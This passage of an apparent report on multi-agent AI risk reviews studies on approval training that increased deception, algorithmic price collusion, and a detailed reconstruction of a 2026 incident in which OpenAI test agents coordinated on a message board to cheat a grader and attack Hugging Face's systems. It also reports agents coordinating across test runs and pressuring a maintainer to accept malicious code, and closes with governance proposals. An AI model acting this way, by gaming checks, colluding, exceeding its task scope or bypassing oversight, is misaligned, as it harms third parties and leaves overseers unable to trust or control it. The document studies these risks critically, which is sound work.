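Much of the dishonesty didn't require a rival agent. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both misbehaved in Vending-Bench 2, where the other parties were simulated suppliers and customers. Competing with other agents in the Arena added new ways to make money at others' expense, such as forming a cartel.

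### Training on an audience's approval

The vending tests examine finished models, whose training outsiders know little about. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, carried out the training themselves. (Moloch comes from a 2014 essay by Alexander, the reviewer of Drexler's report, who used the name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who commented on the versions and voted. El and Zou trained the model on the winning version, including the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. They told the models throughout to remain truthful.

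They then tested each trained model against its untrained original on new items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content. The second method gave these results:

| Job | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
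| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, the average harm rate rose for nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, the exception being Llama's false claims on social media.

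In their summary, El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can sound alarming when the starting rate is low. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is substantial, with Qwen's rate going from 1.7% to 4.8%. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama going from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. For sales and elections, they also pair the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another. The table pairs results from the same training, and these show a less regular link between success and deception. For example, Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better.

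Nobody has to reward lying for this kind of training to increase it. Suppose 2% of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. Among the winners, about 2.4% will contain a false claim. If the model learned to write exactly like the winners, and the researchers repeated the process ten times, the share would reach about 11%. (El and Zou went through the training data only once.)

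Human participants compared sales texts written by Llama with and without the training. In 56.2% of 925 cases, they said the trained model's text made them more likely to buy, close to the 55.9% for the simulated audience. This shows that the gain in persuasion carries over to people, but not that people would keep rewarding false claims after the product arrived.

The characters in the simulation also voted on the messages alone, so a false claim could win votes but couldn't lose any by being exposed. Real buyers return watch cases and write angry reviews, which might reverse the incentive to lie when a claim is easy to check. Such reactions would do less to discourage false claims about a distant bombing, which are harder to check. The researchers mainly compared trained models with untrained ones, so their results don't separate the effect of training on popular texts from the effect of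 further training of any kind.

More importantly for rival agents, neither model learned from a competitor in the ordinary sense, because the "rival" during training was another draft by the same model. A monopolist that wanted more persuasive advertisements could use the same method and would presumably get the same result. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore best read as evidence about approval as a proxy objective, much like Gao and colleagues' reward models. Competition matters because it gives firms a reason to train this way, and to keep doing so when a rival does. The production web relies on the same kind of pressure.

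### Prices above the competitive level

Economists have studied pricing programs for longer than they have studied language model agents, and rivalry is easier to isolate in pricing. If several sellers offer the same product and have the same costs, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the rest. In the simplest theory, the price falls until it barely covers the cost. Anthropic's pricing agents had identical wholesale costs, so this theory predicts that their prices would fall to about that level. Instead, one agent opened the first round by warning that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and the agents soon began to cooperate.

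Much simpler programs can do the same without language. In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated sellers that started with no knowledge of the market. Each program tried out prices, recorded the profits and gradually learned which price paid best after each combination of prices in the previous round. It couldn't send messages, and nobody told it to cooperate. The economists measured the outcome as

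Δ = (π − πᶜ)/(πᵐ − πᶜ)

Here π is the sellers' average profit, πᶜ is their profit under competition and πᵐ is what they would earn by acting as a monopoly. The measure is 0 for perfect competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9 with two sellers, and lower but still well above 0 with three or four.

The programs had also learned something like a threat. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to the old level. This made undercutting unprofitable. The same mechanism lets agents in a loading yard share if they expect to meet again, but here customers pay higher prices because the programs cooperate.

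Critics pointed out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, too many for most real sellers to run. Language models largely avoid this problem because their training text already describes price wars. In a 2024 study, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

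That study also measured how the prompt's wording affected prices. One version told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Another encouraged them to explore aggressive options and reminded them that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned collusion. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts, so customers overpaid in either case, but they overpaid more under the first.

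German petrol stations provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available to them in about 2017, and they must report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used these reports in a study that first appeared in 2020. They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to other stations. Because a station might buy the software in response to changes in its market, they used adoption across its whole brand to predict whether it would adopt.

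In the first version of the study, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by about 28%, and the increase began roughly a year after adoption.

The stations without competitors make this comparison useful, because if the software had only been better at predicting demand, it should have helped them as well. The increase appeared only where programs faced other programs, and it did not depend on simulated customers or prompts that threatened shutdown. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence about rivalry than any of the experiments on language models, although it concerns older and simpler software.

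The delay is consistent with programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. But the researchers couldn't see what the programs were doing. A program can also keep prices high without learning anything, by instantly matching every price cut so that a competitor gains nothing by cutting. The difference hardly matters to drivers, but it might matter in court, since competition law generally forbids agreements and is much harder to apply to sellers that merely react to one another.

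The station owners got what they wanted from their software, so describing each owner's wishes more accurately wouldn't have lowered anyone's petrol bill. Margins didn't change while either of the two stations still set its prices the old way.

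## Recorded incidents with many agents, and expert surveys

For most of the harm that groups of AI agents might do, the only evidence from outside planned experiments comes from incidents that somebody noticed and investigated. The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

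### The Hugging Face incident

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, and told them to use only the flaw named in their task.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the named flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On 8 July, an agent with such a task realised it could leave notes for others on an internal service they all downloaded software from, and it posted a request for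 ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents didn't need to attack anyone to get full marks. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI hadn't set up a check on how they got each flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed a grader would make that check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this nonexistent grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

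The agents organised themselves quite elaborately. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others developed rules for reserving a job or vetoing a plan. (The rules had their limits. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.)

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to reach anyone, and some reported problems to the message board instead.

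### The objective, the group and the test

OpenAI's written instructions were clear, so if the agents had a wrong objective, they got it from training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy it, submitted the copy and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. This is ordinary misspecification, because a stolen answer earned the same reward as an honest one.

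It is less clear why models developed the habit of contacting other agents. OpenAI trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this over to situations without one. That would be a form of goal misgeneralisation. But training later rewarded some of the improvised contact, so it is hard to tell whether the habit comes from a wrong reward or from misgeneralisation.

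The speed at which agents joined the attack suggests the group influenced its members. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent posted a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, the share rose to over 90% within hours. The board also made the agents more capable. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones, however long it ran. Some of that progress came from agents that risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. An agent interested only in its own score would have little reason to do this, although several of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of success.

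The group sometimes restrained its members too. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher for access to a dataset, using an account it had no right to use. Another agent objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Still, agents can act alike without influencing one another. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same model, and copies facing similar impossible tasks might have made the same choice independently. METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. An agent that mentions its peers may also be excusing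 something it would have done anyway.

Anderson points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. An earlier case from training supports this. In May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed tried to use someone else's Hugging Face credentials, which it had found on the internet. OpenAI mentions no other agent in its account of that decision. To measure how much the group added to the cheating, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the board, and neither METR nor OpenAI reports doing so.

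The test conditions also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do and had given them only brief, general instructions about how to behave.

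After the incident, OpenAI ran a new test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. The largest reduction in the models' tendency to break into infrastructure was more than 100-fold. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has a strong interest in showing that its products are safe. Even at face value, it is less reassuring for a large group of agents than for a single agent. If a safeguard cuts each agent's chance of breaking out from 10% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent agents breaks out falls only from near certainty to 63%. If the agents can share what they find, one that breaks out may help the others do the same.

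OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. Its account of the preceding months makes the combination look less rare. The earliest attempt it describes to get around the restrictions came in May, from an agent filling in a spreadsheet that linked to files it couldn't open. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note for any other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Missing files and broken links are common in office work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that people also had chances to intervene. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it.

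The most plausible explanation is that training made the agents willing to cheat, broken tasks gave many of them a reason to, and the board turned scattered attempts into one large attack. How much the board contributed is the least certain part.

The agents didn't hold one another in check, which shows that having many copies of one model gives little protection. The incident doesn't test Drexler's proposal for disrupting collusion, because these agents were neither varied nor rewarded for exposing one another. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

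### Contact between separate test runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less serious than the Hugging Face incident. It still matters because a different company's model had found a similar way to cooperate in a test that treated each run as separate.

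Contact between runs also makes the figures harder to interpret. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions would probably lie between about 5% and 14%. But if an agent in one run can leave an account or a message for an agent in another, one bad run makes others more likely, and the range is wider.

In both cases the agents departed from what their principal wanted. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, by contrast, human hackers split a harmful job into innocent-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

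### Sudden turns and growing ambitions

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes from these incidents that many copies of a model could fail together without sharing a lasting hidden goal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have behaved badly in a particular situation, and other copies in that situation did the same. They may not have had the kind of goal described in many accounts of AI risk, which a system secretly pursues wherever it is. Showing that a model has no such goal therefore doesn't rule out thousands of copies suddenly behaving badly at once.

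Anderson describes two ways this could happen. A bad idea could pass from agent to agent, or something in an environment that many agents share, such as a company's code, could trigger it in all of them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same service. This looks like a mild case of the second. Anderson concludes that the model monitoring a group of agents should differ from the model the agents run on, and ideally come from a different model family. He also notes that one study found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to prevent at present, though it may not have simulated that spread realistically.

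His more speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- If agents in a group sometimes acquire new goals, the more ambitious ones give them more reason to seek influence, and so may spread further.
- When people or accidents break up groups, the more persistent and better hidden ones survive.

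Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed. The agents did look for help after getting stuck, as the first reason predicts, but they got stuck mostly because a task was broken, not because their aim was ambitious. The group's methods became far more ambitious over those days, which is worrying, but its goal was still to pass its tests. He admits that the second reason is even more speculative, and that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

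To support his third reason, he points out that OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board in July and that agents soon built another. This is weak evidence that persistent groups survive, because the new board began with new agents that seem not to have inherited any messages. A habit from training probably carried over instead, since OpenAI had trained the model while an earlier board was in use. If so, the remedy is to change what training rewards as well as to break up groups.

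### Why these cases don't give a rate

Of the 1,200 agents that found the board, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents in general would join one if they got the chance. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, and most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. They also influenced one another, so the attack is statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

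We also don't know how many similar events there have been. OpenAI did not realise that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. A group of agents that quietly shared answers and damaged nothing might never have attracted attention. Organisations that do discover such events may not publish what they find.

Testers choose hard tasks and remove safeguards, so ordinary use is probably safer per run. But there are far more ordinary runs, and the agents in them may have legitimate access to email, money and customer records. Estimating the rate of misconduct in ordinary use would require a random sample of runs, a fixed definition of misconduct, and someone to search the sample for cases nobody had complained about. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs from training and testing, which helps but can't replace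 a sample of runs by customers' agents.

### A survey of 272 experts

Expert judgement is one substitute where rates are missing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI for the period 2025 to 2030 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, explain their answers, read what the others wrote and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds in late 2025.

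Experts estimated severity only for risks they had expertise in. They assigned probabilities to five levels of harm. The highest, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming the world carries on as it is and another assuming governments and organisations take practical, affordable precautions.

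The list has separate entries for misaligned AI and multi-agent risks, and neither is among the five that the experts rated most severe. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them. With precautions, the figure for multi-agent risks must be between about 5% and 10%, because no risk fell below 5% and multi-agent risks were not among the five above 10%. The two figures with precautions therefore differ by at most a few percentage points, which is too little to conclude that experts consider one clearly more dangerous than the other.

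Competition between developers or countries, which can lead them to release unsafe systems, tied for first in severity, with experts putting the chance of catastrophe at 16.6%. This kind of pressure also drives the production web, although the category is more about the people racing to build AI than how their agents behave. With precautions, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the survey. The drop may mean that experts think racing is relatively easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues caution that high estimates also have more room to fall.

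A ranked list of the risks would greatly overstate how much the experts agreed about priorities. The five risks rated most severe had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. When each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. The experts agreed more that users and the public are highly vulnerable to most of the risks, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI have the main responsibility for dealing with them.

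The boundaries between the risks also affect the ranking. The Hugging Face incident would fit under misalignment, multi-agent risks or dangerous capabilities, and an expert worried about such an event could have counted it under any of the three. A low score for multi-agent risks might therefore mean that experts expect little harm from groups of agents, or only that they counted that harm under another category.

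Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The definition of catastrophe also makes them harder to interpret, since a market crash that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people count as equally severe. Some forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures for 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the question in one of them was about 800 million deaths, so the comparison is of limited use. The survey is good evidence that many informed people take these risks seriously and that no single risk dominates their concerns, but it can't establish whether a risk put at 9% is larger than one put at 7%.

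The experts also answered more than six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Surveying them again would show whether the incident changed their view of multi-agent risks, but not whether the new view was more accurate.

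## Proposals for setting objectives for a whole group of systems

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected practical precautions to roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but a survey can't show which precautions would work on a group of systems. Researchers have proposed charging agents for the harm they cause, training them against partners that react, and placing them in institutions with roles, norms and sanctions. All of these still require people to specify something:

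| Proposal | What people have to specify | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for harm | Which effects count as harm, and what each one costs | How agents avoid causing it |
| Training for cooperation | How the other parties react, and which joint results are good | How agents reach those results |
| Institutions for agents | Who may do what, what counts as a violation, and what the penalty is | What the agents want |

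### Charging for harm

Tomašev and colleagues, who warned that AGI might first appear as a patchwork of systems, propose markets in which agents trade under rules that reward safe behaviour. A charge equal to the costs an agent imposes on others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, gives the agent a reason to take those costs into account.

Their main example is a database that many agents search. If one agent fills it with near-duplicates, the other agents' searches become less accurate and more expensive. The market would charge a fee for each entry an agent adds, based on how closely it resembles existing ones. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable one.

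Suppose an agent has a pile of research notes to add. It can upload them all, or first spend some effort removing the repeats. With invented values in euros:

| Choice | Value to the agent's principal | Cost to others | Value to the principal after a charge equal to that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload everything | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Remove the repeats first | 40 | 5 | 35 |

The agent uploads everything if there is no charge. A charge means it does better by removing the repeats, even though its objective is the same and still gives no weight to the other agents.

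The charge depends on an estimate of the cost to others, though. If the market's formula underestimates both costs by the same proportion, the charge still works as long as it captures more than 40% of them. But the agent could spend 2 euros rewording the repeats so that they look new. If the formula then puts the harm at only 6 euros, uploading everything is worth 50 − 2 − 6 = 42 to the principal, and the agent chooses that. The total for everyone is then 50 − 2 − 30 = 18, less than the 20 they would have had with no charge.

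Resemblance can also be the wrong thing to measure. A second report that a supplier has gone bankrupt may look almost identical to the first, but it confirms the news. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, and that using the fee more widely would require a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem. Each estimator would be a proxy objective of the kind Gao and colleagues studied.

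A tiny tax on every message between agents would avoid most of this measurement. Anthropic's agents once sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a hundredth of a cent per request, that would have cost $240, or about $2 per job, while an agent that asked once would have paid almost nothing. But the tax would also fall on useful messages, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that it has risks of its own.

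One proposal relies on reputation and liability to deal with harm that nobody can price in advance. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. An agent that broke the rules would lose access to the market. Agents would also pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit remains available even if the agent disappears, but it has to be large. If cheating is worth 1,000 euros and the overseer catches half of the cheats, the deposit must exceed 2,000 euros, which a small honest firm may not have to spare.

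Liability makes owners pay after harm has happened. Someone must then trace the harm to its cause and put a value on it, which is difficult when many agents contributed. Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, writes that existing law struggles to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the AI itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping records detailed enough to trace a bad outcome through a chain of agents, and adding insurance with risk-based premiums. The insurer would then have to estimate the harm in advance.

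Careful agents may also lose business, because safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let such agents charge more. This helps only if buyers can trust the certificates and care enough about safety to pay the higher price.

Tomašev and colleagues present the market as a design and call for prototypes that start with narrow, easily controlled uses. The charges are meant to supplement a sound objective for each agent.

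### Training against partners that react

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers train and test AI as though the rest of the world would stay the same after its release. In their scenario, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco, competing AI systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist. Hundreds of people can't get dinner even though there are empty tables.

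They formalise the difference with two kinds of evaluation. In a static one, a system's behaviour π earns a score on a fixed set of situations D. In a dynamic one, the situations are D_π, because the people and systems on the other side adapt to π. Suppose that on last year's records, an agent that books two tables and cancels one late gets its user seated 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent that books only one. The static test favours the phantom bookings. If restaurants respond by overbooking and only 60% of the users with two bookings get a seat, a dynamic test shows that the tactic has defeated itself. (The percentages are invented.)

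Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process through which a society settles on good arrangements and moves away from bad ones, and they don't propose adding it to a system's objective as another task to score well on. The process can include competition. It also requires people to accept an arrangement, and they may refuse an efficient one if somebody imposed it on them.

This approach moves much of the specification into the test. The test's designers have to decide how the simulated restaurants learn, how far each side anticipates the other, and which stable arrangement counts as success. If the simulated restaurants are too passive, training will still produce agents that make phantom bookings. Trivedi and colleagues write that no existing evaluation meets all their requirements, and they report no experiment with a system trained this way. They discuss a study in which language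 model agents came to cooperate when groups competed, but those agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with fixed rules and recognisable partners, conditions that favour cooperation.

They would also measure how people's skills change over time. In another of their scenarios, junior radiologists learn from an AI's annotations while their senior colleagues get out of practice, until both groups miss the same errors the AI misses. A test of how well a doctor and an AI perform together today wouldn't reveal this.

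### Helping other agents and refusing them

Developers already write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has final authority over the company's other guidance for training Claude. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises the constitution for not really considering communication between agents and between models. This criticism is about how little attention communication gets, so the constitution may still discuss other agents.

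OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives every instruction a level of authority so that a model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, as the company explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Under the spec, agents that have to fill in missing details themselves should also take care to limit side effects. Ranking instructions by authority helps when two principals want different things. A suggestion from a fellow agent is harder to deal with, because it may be good advice even though the agent has no right to give orders.

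An agent that readily helps other agents is a useful team member, but its helpfulness can also lead it to take part in something it should refuse. Shen and colleagues thought that helpfulness was one reason their teams behaved worse than single agents, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they wanted to help their peers. A suspicious agent is safer in those situations but is usually tiresome to work with.

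Suppose an agent receives 100 requests from colleagues, five of them harmful. If it checks each request instead of agreeing to them all, it might refuse four of the harmful ones and, by mistake, about ten of the useful ones. Checking is worthwhile if a harmful favour does more than two and a half times as much harm as a useful one does good. That is almost certainly true of an agent with access to a hospital's records, but may not be true of one that formats spreadsheets. A developer who trains every copy of a model to treat requests the same way will therefore choose the wrong approach for some uses.

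Limiting what a helper may do avoids some of these judgements. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do one another favours outside the official workflow. Agents told to send requests for changes to other agents' work through an administrator stopped asking each other directly, but they also cooperated less. Norms that limited the helper's actions worked better than norms about where to send requests. Letting agents see each other's messages led them to volunteer help. The tests covered 12 tasks and 20 runs per arrangement with a GPT model, so they are a small sample of one kind of work. The results fit Srinivasan and colleagues' finding that a team did better when one agent had clear responsibility and the authority to act on it.

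### Rules with penalties

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing agents the way institutions govern people. It builds on a scheme from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, who divided a rule into parts: whom it covers, whether it requires or forbids an action, what the action is, when the rule applies, and what happens if it is broken. "Firms must choose their output independently" is only a norm, because it has no penalty. Adding "or else they receive a warning, and then a fine" makes it a rule. The paper compares today's training and prompts to norms, which an agent may override if it gains enough by doing so.

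Their proposed institution is a public list of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the evidence required to change an agent's standing. Simple lists are easy for agents to understand, but they can be too coarse. If suspension is the only penalty, an agent receives the same punishment for a small pricing error as for running a cartel. Risk-averse agents may then avoid legitimate competition, while risk-tolerant agents may break the rules and accept an occasional suspension.

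Agents follow the rules out of self-interest if the penalty is greater than the most they could gain by breaking them, as with the fine for grabbing slots in the loading yard. In the companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) allow for uncertain detection. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* its size and *G* the gain from breaking the rule, they require

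pS ≥ G

False alarms increase the penalty needed to deter offenses. If honest agents are penalized with probability *q*, an offense raises an agent's chance of being penalized by only *p* − *q*, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ *G*. With a gain of 2 points, a 50% chance of catching an offender and a 10% chance of punishing an honest agent, the penalty has to be at least 5 points. At 5 points, an honest agent loses half a point per round on average.

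Whoever writes the rules must still specify the behaviour that the penalties are meant to produce, because the mathematics only covers how to make a chosen outcome stable.

The institutional proposal also conflicts with the market design over secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues publish all the rules and penalties so that agents can predict the consequences of their actions, while Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring so that agents can't evade it. A compromise might be to publish the penalties and keep the exact thresholds secret, as tax authorities announce their fines but not how they select returns for audit.

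### A test in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the institution on two agents that each run a firm. Both firms can make the same two products. Each round, the agents choose how much of each to make, and a product's price falls as total output rises. The agents can't talk, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can still collude by dividing the market, with each firm largely leaving one product to the other.

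One arrangement had no rules. In another, the prompt included a ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the public sales figures for suspicious patterns and could issue warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms could earn back their good standing.

The researchers ran 90 simulations of each arrangement with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

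| | No rules | Written ban | Institution with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The institution lowered the average grade for all six pairings of models, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, according to the researchers' test. Under the written ban, Grok-4 Fast's average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is some evidence against Drexler's hope that variety alone disrupts collusion.

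The improvement probably came partly from repeated correction, not from deterrence alone. The program imposed 427 fines and issued 303 warnings, and it had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. If the agents had understood the rules and responded as the theory predicts, penalties should have been rare.

A more serious difficulty is that the researchers graded collusion by the same two patterns the program penalised, which were specialising in one product and dominating its sales. They measured both relative to a benchmark of ordinary competition. An institution can be expected to reduce whatever it fines, so a fall in these patterns does not show that customers pay less, which is what matters to them.

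In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues that the experiment builds on, one firm often ended up making about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. The price in that study was 100 minus half the total output, so 85 units would sell at 57.50 each. One firm could make the product for 40 and the other for 50. In the competitive benchmark, where each firm chooses the output that is best for it given the other's, they would have made about 73 units between them, and the price would have been about 63.30. Under the new grading scale, the 80–5 split would count as severe collusion, even though customers would pay less than in the benchmark.

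This calculation is for a typical result of the earlier study, and agents in the new experiment may have behaved differently. In the new experiment, profits were 16% lower with the institution than without rules, but fines may account for part of the drop. The main results don't include the prices customers paid.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to stay within the thresholds. One condition for lifting a penalty is that the squares of the firms' market shares add up to no more than 0.65. A firm with 77% of a product's sales and a competitor with 23% would meet this condition. They also note that most markets have far more than the two firms in their experiment, and the models they used are well behind the strongest now available. The experiment is good evidence that penalties can change agents' behaviour when a prompt alone doesn't, but weaker evidence that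 this institution protects the public.

### Does a group-level target only move the problem?

Großmann thinks that people who propose a separate standard for groups concede a basic weakness of alignment, which is that people must establish it again at every level. If aligning each system were enough, nobody would need a standard for the group. An aligned group also interacts with other people, institutions and changing incentives, where its alignment may also fail.

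The database fee could have this problem even if its formula were perfect. The companies that pay the most might persuade the market's operator to lower the fee, or move their agents to a market without one. They could do this even if every agent served its principal and every market enforced its own rules. Somebody would then have to set rules for the markets, and perhaps later for the governments that compete to host them.

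Großmann admits that the experiments on groups don't prove that alignment fails to carry over from individual agents to the group, because none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The loading yard example avoids this problem by assuming that its agents are perfectly loyal. He also considers the proposal to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. He finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that people would then have to define a fair process.

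Moving a problem can still make it smaller. When the four furniture makers' agents padded their orders for hinges, the supplier could have shared out its stock according to what each firm bought last year. The agents would then have had no reason to pad, and nobody would have needed to know what kind of cupboard each firm makes. (A firm that opened this year would object, so the supplier would need another rule for newcomers.)

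Osmond takes a more general version of this argument from Pierucci and colleagues. Checking 1,000 agents individually and in pairs involves 499,500 pairs, whereas using an institution involves checking its rules once and then monitoring 1,000 agents. This comparison is too favourable to institutions, because whether the rules work depends on how agents respond to them, including in groups larger than two. Still, one set of rules is easier to inspect and correct than the objectives of 1,000 systems.

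Human institutions are the best evidence that an unfinished specification can be good enough. Traffic laws work even though legislators don't know where anyone is driving. Trivedi and colleagues describe legal systems as general rules combined with open procedures that let the people affected contribute what they know, contest decisions and demand reasons. People don't have to write down everything they want in advance if they can object to a bad result and get it changed.

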